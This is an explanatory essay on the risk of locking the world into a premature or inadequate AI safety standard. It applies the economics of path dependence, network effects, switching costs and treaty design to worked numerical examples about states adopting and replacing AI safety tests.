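# The risk of locking the world into a premature or inadequate AI safety standard

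## What it would mean to lock in an AI safety standard

An AI safety standard is a shared set of rules for measuring an AI system's dangers, limiting its capabilities, or specifying safeguards and reporting. Governments, companies and standards bodies are working on such standards while AI systems are still changing quickly. A common standard would make those systems easier to compare and oversee. It would also carry the risk of what economists call lock-in, which is familiar from older technologies. Once nearly everybody follows one standard, nobody may find it worthwhile to switch, even after a better one appears.

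The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks for policymakers, describes a similar but broader "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

### Standards and AI safety standards

In the broad sense, a standard is a rule, measure or specification that many parties follow, whether by law, agreement or habit. Standards bodies use the word more narrowly. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts an international definition, under which a standard is a written set of rules or guidelines for repeated use that the participants have agreed on by consensus and a recognised organisation has approved. This excludes much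 of what guides engineers in practice. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) also counts PyTorch and TensorFlow, two software libraries for building AI systems, which can become standards through market competition without a committee. It borrows a looser definition from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal: "a guide for behavior and for judging behavior". The part about judging behavior matters for safety because a regulator or customer needs something to check a developer against.

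Organisations adopt most standards voluntarily, but a voluntary standard can become binding if lawmakers cite it in regulation, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out. Habit can have a similar effect. If every large AI developer runs the same few tests before a release, and regulators and journalists treat a pass as good enough, those tests become an evaluation norm, a customary way of testing AI systems that counts as sufficient evidence, whether or not anyone has written it into a formal standard.

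AI safety standards fall into four kinds. A measure specifies how to assess some property of a system. One example would be a common test of how far an AI model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen, with the same questions and scoring in every laboratory. NIST's list of topics for AI standards includes methods and metrics for testing. A capability limit sets a level of ability that a model may not exceed, or may exceed only under stated conditions. For example, a limit might bar developers from releasing any model that scores above 60 per cent on the pathogen test. The paper on AI safety institutes gives "safety thresholds" for frontier models, the most capable and potentially dangerous ones, as an example of a standard that like-minded countries might set together.

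A required safeguard is a protection that a developer must build in or maintain. Cihon mentions fail-safe design, in which a system that malfunctions switches to a harmless state. A reporting rule specifies what a developer must disclose, to whom and when. For example, it might require developers to report any serious accident to a regulator within three days.

These kinds of standard depend on one another. A limit of 60 per cent is meaningless until everyone agrees on the test, and if the test leaves out a way a model could help a poisoner, the limit won't cover it either.

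### How a standard spreads and why it stays

Puffert's *Path Dependence* introduces the economics of lock-in with the simple example of railway gauge, the width between the rails. The most common gauge is 4 feet 8½ inches. George Stephenson, the engineer behind the earliest modern railways, kept it from his work on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. Over half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge.

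Part of the reason is a network effect, which is the gain an adopter gets when another party adopts the same standard. A railway benefits when a connecting line shares its gauge, because trains can run straight through. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) separates direct network effects from indirect ones. Telephone users gain directly when more people have telephones, while computer users gain indirectly when more people buy the same hardware, because that encourages firms to write software for it. A test for AI models could in principle have both effects. As more laboratories adopted it, each could compare its results with more of the others, and more auditors would learn to run it.

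The broader term, increasing returns to adoption, covers every case in which a standard becomes more attractive as its use grows, whether through network effects, learning, or investment built around it. Manufacturers, for example, tend to make a product better and more cheaply after years of making it, which favours the established product even where users don't benefit from others using it.

With increasing returns, there may be a tipping point, a number of adopters beyond which each remaining party does better by joining, even if it would have preferred a different standard. Before that point, joining can leave a party worse off if too few others join.

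Which standard is adopted first can depend on small things, such as where Stephenson happened to have worked. An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and benefits. Early adopters therefore have unusual influence, which Klemperer calls "excess early power". The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known and most disputed example of path dependence.

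The switching cost of a standard is the burden of replacing it with another, including retraining, re-testing, renegotiation and lost comparability with old results. A railway that changes gauge must pay for the conversion, and its trains can no longer run onto its neighbours' lines unless the neighbours convert too. Lock-in is the state in which no party gains by abandoning the common standard on its own, even if an alternative is better. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) applies the term both to customers who cannot easily leave a seller and to whole markets tied to an early choice. The second use is the relevant one for AI safety standards, with states and companies in place of customers.

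Lock-in is not always a mistake, as an invented example shows. Ten laboratories use test A, and each gets a benefit of 10 from it. Test B is better and would give each laboratory 16 if all ten used it, but a laboratory using B alone would get only 4 because it couldn't compare its results with any other laboratory's. Switching costs each laboratory 3. A laboratory that switched alone would end up with 1 instead of 10, so none does. If all ten switched together, each would end up with 13, a gain of 3. As long as arranging the joint switch would cost less than 3 per laboratory, the lock-in is inefficient, meaning that it persists even though a joint switch would be worth its full cost. If the switching cost were 8 instead, a joint switch would leave each laboratory with only 8, so the laboratories would be right to keep A even though they would still be locked in to the poorer test.

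### Why anyone would want a standard to tip

Tipping is attractive, even though it can end in lock-in, because the usual alternative, punishment, is weak.

Cihon distinguishes two kinds of standard by the parties' incentives. "Network standards", such as Wi-Fi protocols, need little policing once they exist, because everyone gains by following them. "Enforced standards" address harm to outsiders. A factory that ignores a pollution standard saves money while others breathe the smoke, so somebody has to inspect it and penalize breaches. An AI safety rule could easily be the second kind, if a developer pays for a safeguard that mostly benefits other people.

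That kind of enforcement is hard to arrange between sovereign states. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes the difficulties with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that capped the emissions of industrialised countries. Under its compliance scheme, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in the first period had to make 130 tonnes of extra cuts in the next. But the next period's cap needed that country's own consent, so it could hold out for a generous cap and escape the penalty. Trade sanctions would be a stronger penalty, but more severe threats are usually less credible. Countries may also dispute anyone's right to impose sanctions, and retaliate.

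A self-spreading standard could avoid some of these problems. Once enough states adopt it, joining becomes in the remaining states' interest, and membership could become nearly universal without anyone punishing those who stay out. Barrett (2022), in *Getting to Zero*, models climate treaties designed to reach such a tipping point. Similarly, a reluctant state might adopt an AI safety standard because its companies want their test results to be accepted abroad.

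Even the treaties that encourage this hope allow for some sanctions. Barrett contrasts decades of failed attempts to limit oil dumping at sea with the technical standards for tankers that entered into force in 1983 and, in his judgement, succeeded. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* explains that the tanker treaty lets countries close their ports to ships that fall short of certain technical standards. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, includes a ban on trade in those chemicals with countries outside it. By Barrett's account, the threat of that ban was enough, and the parties never had to carry it out. So the realistic hope is for a treaty that needs less coercion, some of which perhaps only has to be threatened.

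Increasing returns would continue after the last state had joined, so leaving would remain unattractive even if the standard were poor.

### Premature and inadequate standards

According to Puffert, Paul David, one of the economists who developed the idea of path dependence, argued in 1987 that it sometimes matters because lock-in may come too quickly, before anyone knows what the different paths would yield. A premature standard is one that its adopters fix before they know enough to choose well among the candidates. NIST warns that a standard which gets ahead of the underlying science "may prove unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Choosing without enough knowledge makes a bad standard more likely, but not certain.

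An inadequate standard does not provide the safety people rely on it for, regardless of when they adopted it. A standard can be premature, inadequate, or both, as these invented cases show.

| | Adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| **Premature:** adopters did not yet know enough to choose well | Officials draw up an accident-reporting form in a hurry, and it happens to ask the right questions | Researchers build a test around the first dangerous models, and it misses the dangers of later ones |
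| **Not premature:** adopters knew enough to choose well | After years of trials, laboratories settle on the test that best predicts real harm | Negotiators know which capability limit would be safe and agree on a laxer one to keep everybody in |

The bottom right-hand case is easy to forget in an argument about timing. Something like it happened with the Kyoto Protocol. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan said they would ratify only if they received generous accounting for their carbon "sinks", such as forests. According to Barrett, the concession increased participation but reduced the treaty's overall effect. That weakness came from bargaining, and more years of climate research would probably not have fixed it.

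The two faults also come to light at different times. Whether a standard is premature depends on what its adopters know when they adopt it, so an observer can raise the objection immediately. Inadequacy may show only when something goes wrong. It can also develop later, because a safeguard that suffices for this year's models may fail with next year's. An adequate standard can therefore become inadequate even if its text stays the same.

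### The lock-in argument

The argument against adopting a common AI safety standard early has four premises.

1. Adoption of a common AI safety standard has increasing returns, so that the standard becomes more attractive to each state or company as others take it up.
2. States and companies would choose the standard before the science is mature.
3. A poor choice would persist after better ones appear.
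4. The loss from that persistence would exceed the loss from waiting.

If all four hold, the world should put off a common standard, or at least avoid letting one tip.

Someone could accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion, if they think the world would rush into a mediocre standard, notice, and replace it. The third premise rules this out, and it does not follow from the first. Increasing returns deter a party from leaving on its own, but they do not by themselves prevent a group whose members can talk to each other from leaving together. The third premise also does not strictly need the first, since a law can keep a standard in place even if nobody finds it attractive.

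The second premise concerns only prematurity. If it is false, the choice could still be poor for the reasons in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, but waiting for better science would then be the wrong remedy.

The fourth premise compares two harms. The first is the chance that an early choice is poor, multiplied by the harm it does each year relative to the better alternative and by the number of years before anyone replaces it. The second is the yearly harm of having no common standard, multiplied by the years of delay. Waiting also has an option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and adopters give up some of this when they commit to one standard. Klemperer makes the same point about markets, where buyers who all settle on one network lose the chance to benefit if a currently inferior technology later becomes superior. How much they lose depends on how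 hard it is to reverse the choice. An early standard might be well worth having if its adopters could replace it in two years, but might not be if replacing it took thirty.

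## How increasing returns tip a group to one standard

The first premise of the lock-in argument is that adopting a common AI safety standard has increasing returns. The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how such returns can affect a population of adopters, first in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and then in the better-known *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

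The working paper begins with an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and no driver cares which side of the road to use. At first people drive on both sides. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, the remaining drivers soon switch to it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, because the outcome might depend on something as small as a dog running into the road.

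### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Half the adopters are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. Each adopter keeps the old machine until it wears out, then must immediately choose A or B and stay with it. Observers don't know when each machine will fail, so the two types seem to arrive in random order, as if by coin toss.

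An adopter's payoff has a fixed part, which reflects its own preference, and a part that rises with the number of people who have already chosen the same technology. If nA and nB are the numbers of past adopters, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| **R-type** | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| **S-type** | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

R-types start out preferring A, so aR is larger than bR, and S-types start out preferring B, so bS is larger than aS. With increasing returns, r and s are both positive. An S-type will choose A once A's lead, nA − nB, exceeds (bS − aS)/s, because A then has the higher payoff. Likewise, an R-type will choose B once B's lead exceeds (aR − bR)/r.

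For example, suppose that each type's favourite technology is worth 16 at the start, the other is worth 7, and each past adoption of a technology adds 2 to its value. An S-type then initially values B 9 more than A. If A is four adopters ahead, its lead is worth 8 and the S-type still chooses B, but a lead of five is worth 10, so the S-type chooses A. From then on both types choose A, so its lead can only grow. Likewise, if B gets five ahead, both types choose B from then on.

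Before either technology reaches that point, A's lead goes up by one whenever an R-type arrives and down by one whenever an S-type does. Arthur proves that this random walk is certain to hit one of the two limits. With these numbers, that takes 25 arrivals on average.

The first few adopters strongly affect which standard wins. A and B start with equal chances, but a lead of one raises A's chance of winning to 60 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 80. These figures come from the gambler's ruin formula, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, applies to the model. (The appendix swaps the chances of A and B when the two types of adopter are equally common, but its general formula is right.) By the same formula, if 60 per cent of adopters preferred A, B would still win about 12 per cent of the time.

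One technology drives out the other only when returns are increasing. With constant returns, R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B, so each technology ends up with about half the market. With diminishing returns, a technology becomes less appealing as it gets ahead, so the market again divides evenly.

Increasing returns also make the outcome hard to reverse. Frattini explains in *Competing technologies, increasing returns and the role of historical events*, a set of lecture slides on the 1989 paper, that the subsidy needed to change people's choices grows without limit after lock-in. In the invented example, bringing S-types back to B would take a subsidy of just over 1 when A is five adopters ahead, and more than 191 when A is 100 ahead.

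The harm in this version of the model is fairly modest, though. If A wins, the R-types get the technology they prefer. Each S-type is worse off by 9 than if B had been developed as much as A, but A is not the worse technology for everyone.

### When the better option starts behind

Arthur has a second example in which the winner can be worse for everyone. All the adopters are now identical, so the order in which they arrive doesn't matter. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists who doubt that markets often lock in bad choices, reproduce his figures in their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* (1998). These are some of them:

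| Previous adoptions of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from A** | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| **Payoff from B** | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 22 | 34 |

The first adopter would get a return of 10 from A or 4 from B, and so chooses A. That makes A slightly better for the next adopter, while B still offers only 4 because nobody has tried it. Each later adopter therefore chooses A too. After 100 adoptions A returns 20, but B would have returned 34 if people had adopted it instead.

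Liebowitz and Margolis object that adopters with any foresight would avoid this, because a first adopter who knew that another hundred were coming would see that everyone would do better with B. They assume that all users share in later improvements, so an early adopter of B would eventually receive 34 too. In Arthur's model, however, an adopter's payoff is fixed at the moment of choice. The first person to choose B gets 4 however many others follow, so foresight gives that person no reason to choose it.

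On Arthur's assumption, somebody has to compensate the early adopters for B to catch on. If 100 people all chose B instead of A, the first 30 would lose 93 in total and the later ones would gain 483. The later adopters could easily compensate the early ones, but they haven't arrived yet, and Arthur blames the inefficiency on the lack of a market for such a deal. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B would have a reason to offer early users a discount and recover the money later, and that if nobody owned B, the adopters could agree among themselves to choose it.

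A shared test for AI models probably fits Liebowitz and Margolis's assumption better than Arthur's. A laboratory that adopts the test early can compare its results with those of later adopters and use later versions of the test. Foresight and agreement therefore matter more for such a test than in Arthur's basic model, but they don't always favour the better option. Arthur's 1989 paper finds that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse, because if everyone expects A to win, they have more reason to choose A immediately.

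Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that Arthur's example depends on B starting behind and then improving faster than A. They think network effects are more likely to be about the same for two rival standards. In that case, the better standard would also be the better choice for the first adopter, and a group with no existing standard would have no trouble choosing it. But a group that already uses the worse standard can still have trouble leaving it.

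### A game of one hundred states

Suppose that 100 states all use standard A, an early test for dangerous AI systems. Researchers then develop standard B, a better test. A has a quality of 10 and B has a quality of 30. Each state's benefit from using a standard equals the standard's quality plus 1 for each state using it, including itself. This example leaves out switching costs, which would make leaving A harder.

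While everyone uses A, each state gets 10 + 100 = 110. If everyone used B, each would get 30 + 100 = 130. But a state that switched to B alone would get only 30 + 1 = 31.

A state prefers B only if at least 41 states, itself included, would be using it. Let n be the number of B users if the state joins, counting the state itself. Joining is worth 30 + n to the state. If it stays with A instead, there are 101 − n users of A, so staying is worth 111 − n. Joining is better when 30 + n is greater than 111 − n, which requires n to be greater than 40.5.

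| Other states already using B | Payoff from staying with A | Payoff from joining B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 31 |
| 20 | 90 | 51 |
| 39 | 71 | 70 |
| 40 | 70 | 71 |
| 60 | 50 | 91 |
| 99 | 11 | 130 |

Quality still matters in this game. If everyone used B, 61 states would have to switch to make A attractive again, compared with the 41 that B needs. A group can therefore move to the better standard more easily than it can move away from it, but it will stay with the worse one if no state switches first.

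An agreement among 41 states would be enough to start the change, but if nobody followed, each of them would get 71, well below the 110 it had before. A group would need at least 81 members to be better off than before even if nobody else joined. A smaller group would have to rely on the others seeing that B had become the better choice and switching to it.

### Treaties designed to tip

Scott Barrett applied the idea to environmental treaties. In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006), he considers countries that can cut emissions by conventional means or adopt a new technology that becomes cheaper as more countries use it. *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies* (Narita and Wagner, 2011) sets out his model and gives a formula for its tipping point.

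Each country that adopts the technology gives itself and every other country a benefit of bx. Adopting alone costs cx, and the cost to each adopter falls by cx/N for each other adopter, where N is the number of countries. A country that sticks with conventional cuts gets a net benefit of v from its own efforts. Adopting becomes as good as sticking with conventional cuts when the number of other adopters reaches N × (1 + v/cx − bx/cx).

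In another invented example, there are 100 countries, with bx = 40, cx = 100 and v = 10. A lone adopter would pay 100 for a benefit of 40. With 70 others, the cost would fall to 30, leaving a net benefit of 10, the same as from conventional cuts. With all 99 others, the cost would fall to 1. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which no country adopts the technology and one in which every country does, and all the countries prefer the second.

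Tipping depends on the falling cost. If the cost stayed at 100, no country would adopt the technology for its own sake, even though each adoption would bring the world a total benefit of 4,000. This would be an ordinary prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does better by leaving the work to others. Barrett's 2022 paper on climate technology treaties similarly uses a more general model to show that switching technologies is a prisoners' dilemma when increasing returns are weak and a coordination game when they are strong enough. Research that makes the new technology cheaper can lower the tipping point, or even turn the dilemma into a coordination game.

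In Barrett's treaty, countries first decide whether to join, then the members decide together whether to switch, and then the non-members decide individually. The members switch only if there are enough of them to reach the tipping point, and once they switch, every non-member has a reason to follow. Working backwards, Barrett concludes that all countries join and switch. In the game of one hundred states, a treaty could similarly be written to take effect only after 41 states had signed, so that no state had to act alone.

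Oil tankers are a real example, discussed in Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). An empty tanker needs ballast water for stability. Tankers used to carry this water in their cargo tanks and pump it into the sea before loading, along with leftover oil. MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, required new equipment, including separate ballast tanks. According to *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Narita and Wagner, 2017), tanker owners gained more from installing the equipment as more ports complied with the agreement. Participation therefore became more attractive once the group had reached a critical size.

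It isn't obvious why separate tanks would have a network effect, since they cost the shipowner money and the cleaner sea mostly benefits other people. Much of the effect plausibly came from the ports' power to turn away ships that didn't meet the standard. If one port refuses a tanker, the owner can send it elsewhere, but if most ports refuse it, the ship is almost useless. On this reading, the treaty created increasing returns for a safeguard that had few of its own. The drafters of an AI safety standard might try to do the same by restricting market access to systems that meet it.

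### Why expectations matter

Barrett's 2006 model treats adoption as a game that countries play once. Real countries adopt new technologies over years, and some cannot adopt them as early as others. Narita and Wagner therefore divide countries into frontrunners, which can adopt a technology immediately, and followers, which can adopt it only in a second period.

Suppose that 60 of the 100 countries in the previous example are frontrunners. If they all adopt the technology, each has 59 other adopters and pays 41 for a benefit of 40. Conventional cuts would have given each a net benefit of 10. A follower that joined alone would have 60 other adopters, still short of the 70 it needs. The frontrunners would do better than with conventional cuts only if at least 12 followers adopted the technology together. The frontrunners would therefore need to believe at the outset that the followers would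 join, and the followers would need to trust one another.

Narita and Wagner then let every country adopt or abandon the technology at any time, at a cost that rises with the number of countries changing at once. They find that the starting point sometimes determines whether the group moves to full adoption or to none. In other cases, either outcome can follow from the same starting point, depending on what the countries expect. This happens when countries are patient, switching is cheap and the technology's running costs fall steeply as more countries use it.

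Expectations can also undo a treaty. If countries think others are about to abandon the technology, they have a reason to abandon it first. This change in expectations could help a group escape a poor standard, which somewhat reduces the risk of lock-in. But it could also cause a good standard to collapse even though all its members would prefer to keep it.

Narita and Wagner suggest that long-term goals, such as the limits on global warming in the Paris Agreement, can help by giving countries a shared expectation. Governments would find it difficult to make a binding promise because they can't foresee elections, economic growth or technical progress that far ahead. An international commitment to replace an AI safety test when a better one appears might similarly give each state some reason to think the others would switch too, although states might not believe it.

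### Whether AI safety standards have increasing returns

None of this applies to a standard that only imposes costs, as one of Cihon's "enforced standards" might. A capability limit may prevent a developer from selling its best model, and a required safeguard may be expensive to maintain. These costs don't necessarily fall as more participants adopt the standard, so each state or company may leave the work to others.

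Climate policy shows how commitments by individual countries can fail. After a conference in Toronto in 1988 called for a 20 per cent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to make the cut at home. None of them did, according to Barrett's 2008 paper on climate treaties, which explains that a country acting alone pays the whole cost and gets little of the benefit. Carbon-intensive industry can also move to countries without limits, a problem known as "leakage". Strict AI limits in some countries could similarly send developers or customers to others. Staying out would then become more attractive as more states adopted the limits, the opposite of a network effect.

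Compliance costs don't always prevent tipping. Suppose a standard costs each state 30, after subtracting the safety benefit from its own compliance, and each user gains 1 for every state using the standard, including itself. Joining is then worthwhile for the thirty-first state and every later one. If the cost were 120, joining wouldn't be worthwhile even for the last of 100 states. Compliance costs therefore prevent tipping if the network gain from full membership is smaller than the cost, which depends on where the gains would come from.

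Mutual recognition of tests is perhaps the most promising source of increasing returns. A developer that sells a model in 20 countries might have to pass 20 different tests. If those countries accepted one another's results, the developer would need only one test, and each further country that joined would save it another. This is close to the constant gain per user in the game of one hundred states. But the benefit would go mainly to developers with foreign customers, so a state whose companies sell only at home would have less reason to join. Governments might also be reluctant to rely on a foreign laboratory's judgement where national security is involved.

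Comparable results would also become more useful as more developers took the same test, but this network gain might level off sooner. Once the ten largest developers have taken the test, an eleventh may add little. If so, two groups of countries could each use their own standard and still get most of the benefit of comparison, and the world might end up with two standards rather than tip to one.

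Shared evaluators could make a standard cheaper or better as its use grew, because they would gain experience and more developers would share the cost of their equipment. Arthur's working paper gives the similar example of supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once people had experience of flying them. But it also mentions hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as suitable dam sites run out. Skilled evaluators could also be scarce. If a standard spread faster than people could learn to apply it, each new adopter would lengthen the wait for the others.

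These are reasons to expect some network gain, and none of them says how large it would be. The size matters a great deal, as varying the gain per user in the game of one hundred states shows:

| Network gain per user | States needed before B is attractive | Result for a state that switches alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | gains 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 11 | loses 4.75 |
| 0.5 | 31 | loses 29.5 |
| 1 | 41 | loses 79 |
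| 5 | 49 | loses 475 |

At a gain of 0.2 there is no lock-in, because B's higher quality outweighs the loss of A's network and each state can switch without waiting for the others. As the gain rises, the number of states that must switch together levels off at about half the group, but the loss to a state that switches first keeps growing.

If the increasing returns to AI safety standards are weak, the first premise of the lock-in argument fails. States could replace a poor standard one at a time, although a law might still keep it in place. But such a standard would also be unlikely to spread by itself, so its supporters would need penalties or other inducements to get reluctant states to adopt it. Anyone who expects a standard to become universal without much enforcement is assuming strong increasing returns, so they have to take the danger of lock-in seriously.

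The pull towards a single standard is probably stronger for some kinds of standard than for others. Tests and reporting formats have the clearest network gains, because people can recognise, compare and reuse the results. Capability limits and safeguards have the weakest, unless states make compliance a condition of recognition or market access, much as the tanker treaty did with access to ports. So a common test is the part of an AI safety regime that a group is most likely to settle on and keep, and any limit that refers to the test would inherit its faults.

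## When lock-in is a mistake and when it is not

The game of one hundred states left out the cost of switching from one test to another. Adding that cost shows when the states should leave test A for the better test B.

### Counting the cost of the move

In that game, each state gets 110 if all 100 use A and 130 if all use B. Suppose switching reduces a state's payoff by 15, because it has to retrain its evaluators and test its models again. If all the states switch together, each gets 115, which is 5 more than before, but a state that switches alone gets only 16. If the reduction is 25 instead, switching together leaves each state with 105, so the states are right to keep A even though they all agree that B is the better test.

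| Switching cost per state | Payoff if all keep A | Payoff if all switch to B | Payoff to a lone switcher | States needed before joining B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 130 | 31 | 41 |
| 15 | 110 | 115 | 16 | 49 |
| 25 | 110 | 105 | 6 | 54 |

A lone switcher loses in every row, so the states are locked in whatever the switching cost. Whether the lock-in is also inefficient depends on the gain and the full cost of a joint move. Let uA and uB be each state's payoff when everybody uses A or B, c the switching cost per state, N the number of states, and K the total cost of organising the move. Lock-in is then inefficient when

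N × (uB − uA) > N × c + K.

At a switching cost of 15, the condition holds only if organising the move costs less than 500 in total. At 25, it fails even if organising costs nothing.

A fairer measure of K is the cost of the cheapest procedure that would work. If K included all the quarrelling and delay that actually happens, almost any outcome could be called efficient. If the only way to replace A were a new treaty that cost 600 to negotiate, the states should keep A. But if a standing committee could arrange the same move for 50, keeping A would be a mistake, however much the treaty would have cost.

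The answer also depends on how long B would last. The payoffs here are totals for the whole time the states expect to use a test. If the payoffs were yearly and the switching cost were paid only once, B's extra 20 a year would cover even a cost of 25 in fifteen months. But a replacement that became outdated within a year wouldn't be worth that cost, and AI tests can become outdated quickly.

Since the condition compares totals, a worthwhile move can still leave some states worse off. Suppose switching would cost 50 states 5 each and the other 50, which have written test A into their laws, 25 each. The average cost is still 15 and a joint move still brings a total gain of 500, but the first 50 states gain 15 each and the others lose 5 each. If each low-cost state paid 10 to a high-cost one, all 100 would gain 5.

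Without those payments, the low-cost states might go first, hoping the others would follow. They would get 75 each and the rest would get 60. A high-cost state that then joined them alone would get only 56, so the world would stay divided between two tests, although every state would prefer a single one. Farrell and Klemperer call this "splintering". One of their examples is the fax machine. It was invented in 1843, but on one account, competing incompatible systems held it back until manufacturers agreed on a standard in the late 1970s.

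### When everybody wants to leave

With a switching cost of 15 for every state, all 100 want the same outcome, so it may seem odd that they could fail to reach it. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that the benefits of a common standard cannot trap an industry in an inferior one as long as the firms have identical preferences and complete information, so that each knows what the others want.

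If the states choose one at a time, in public, and only once, we can work out what they will do by starting from the last decision. If 99 states have already moved to B, the last one gets 115 by following and 11 by staying behind, so it will follow. The ninety-ninth state can predict this and moves too, and the same reasoning applies to each state before it. The first state can therefore expect all the others to follow, and it moves because 115 is better than 110.

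Farrell and Klemperer find this fairly convincing for two parties but "surely too strong" for many. The first of 100 states to move has to trust a long chain of predictions about what the others want and how well they reason. It gains 5 if everyone follows and loses 94 if no one does. If those were the only two outcomes, it should move only when it is about 95 per cent sure that everyone will follow.

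A large member can make the chain much shorter. If a bloc of 48 states switched together, each of the remaining 52 would do better by joining them, whatever the others did. Farrell and Klemperer therefore expect groups with a few dominant members to escape lock-in more easily, provided that the members agree on what to switch to. A handful of governments with large markets for AI systems might be able to start such a switch.

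When the parties don't know one another's preferences, they can fail to make a worthwhile move. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". For example, suppose the states form two blocs of 50, and switching takes 15 off each state's payoff. If one bloc moves and the other follows, each state gets 115. If the other doesn't follow, each state in the first bloc gets 65. The first bloc should move only if it thinks the chance of being followed is at least 90 per cent. If each bloc would follow but thinks there is only an 80 per cent chance that the other would, neither moves.

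The blocs could talk, but they might not believe each other. If switching would cost the second bloc 40 per state, it would prefer everyone to keep A, which gives its members 110, over everyone moving to B, which gives them 90. But if the first bloc moved anyway, the second would follow, because staying behind would give its members only 60. The second bloc therefore has a reason to bluff that it will never leave A. According to Farrell and Klemperer, Farrell and Saloner showed that talking does not necessarily solve the problem when each side's preferences are private.

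### Moving too late and moving too soon

Real transitions take time because contracts and laws expire on different dates. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that this can also cause excess inertia. If the transition has to be gradual, early adopters of the new standard bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with the "installed base", the people who already use the old standard.

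Moving first can greatly benefit the group but leave the state that does it worse off for many years. If the payoffs in the game are yearly and switching itself is free, a state that moves to B four years before the others loses 79 a year while it waits, or 316 altogether. It then gains 20 a year, so it needs almost 16 more years to break even. The other 99 states lose only 1 a year each during the wait. Once they have moved, the group gains 2,000 a year and makes up all its losses within five months.

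Economists compare parties in this position to penguins that all want to dive in for fish, but would each rather another went first in case there are predators in the water. They also compare them to horses tied together, which stay where they are because none can leave without the rest. An agreed date might be enough to get the parties to move together. If they can't all move on the same date, somebody may have to compensate whoever goes first.

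Farrell and Klemperer also cite a rule of thumb from Andy Grove of Intel that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better" to succeed. The game gives a similar figure. Even with free switching, a lone state would prefer B only if B's quality were above 109, almost eleven times A's.

Groups can also move too readily, because people who switch can ignore the harm to those they leave behind. Farrell and Saloner call this tendency "excess momentum". Suppose 60 of the 100 states cannot leave A because their laws require it, while the other 40 can move at no cost to a new test with a quality of 80. If the 40 move together, each gets 120 instead of 110, but each of the 60 drops from 110 to 70 because it has lost 40 partners. The movers gain 400 in total, and the others lose 2,400.

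A group can also switch too soon, when it would do better to keep its current standard. With a switching cost of 25, all 100 states should keep A. But if 53 of them switched by mistake, each of the other 47 would do better by following than by staying with a shrinking group. All 100 would then end up with 105 instead of 110.

*Neo-Luddite's Lament* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 2000) considers software whose new versions can read old files but whose old versions cannot read new ones. Once some people upgrade, others have to do the same to keep exchanging files, and upgrades can come too often. Frequent new editions of an AI safety test could similarly force small developers to pay for re-testing each time just to keep their results comparable.

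### Three degrees of path dependence

It can therefore be right to keep an old standard and a mistake to adopt a new one. Liebowitz and Margolis deal with this by dividing path dependence into three degrees. *Unlocking Technology* (Spulber 2008) sets out these degrees in a critique of the use of lock-in arguments in competition law.

First-degree path dependence means only that people's choices depend on where they start. A laboratory that already owns the equipment for one test may sensibly choose differently from one buying its first equipment. In second-degree path dependence, people choose as well as they can with the information they have, but later regret the choice because they learn that something else would have been better. The states are in this position if they adopted A before anyone had thought of B and would now have to pay 25 each to switch.

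In the third degree, people could have known about and reached a better outcome, but failed to. This fits the states that keep A when switching costs only 15, provided that organising the move is cheap enough. Liebowitz and Margolis count only this degree as an economic failure, and they doubt that it happens much. According to Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, they contend that nobody has satisfactorily documented a plausible case, not even the famous case of the keyboard.

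Their classification helps in deciding whether to intervene when a group already has a standard. If the states are merely unlucky, forcing them to switch would make things worse. Spulber objects that people who speak of third-degree errors assume a government could identify the right path and put everyone on it. Any international body that proposed to replace an AI safety test would face the same doubt about whether it could do this.

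The classification is less useful for judging the decision to adopt a standard at all. If states choose A in ignorance and later regret it, their regret is only second-degree. But they may have known at the time that they were ignorant, and that researchers would probably learn a good deal within a year or two. A could then have been the best choice among the available tests, even though it was a mistake, given what they knew, to choose any test so early. So the lack of a third-degree error doesn't establish whether they should have waited.

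### Who would organise the move

Spulber goes further than Liebowitz and Margolis and argues that coordination removes the problem of technology lock-in. In small groups, people can bargain over which technology to use. Those who benefit from using the same one often already know one another as relatives, friends or business partners, which makes it easier to agree. In large groups, the firms that sell a technology have a reason to bring its users together. Firms can also make rival products work with one another, so that users don't all have to choose the same one.

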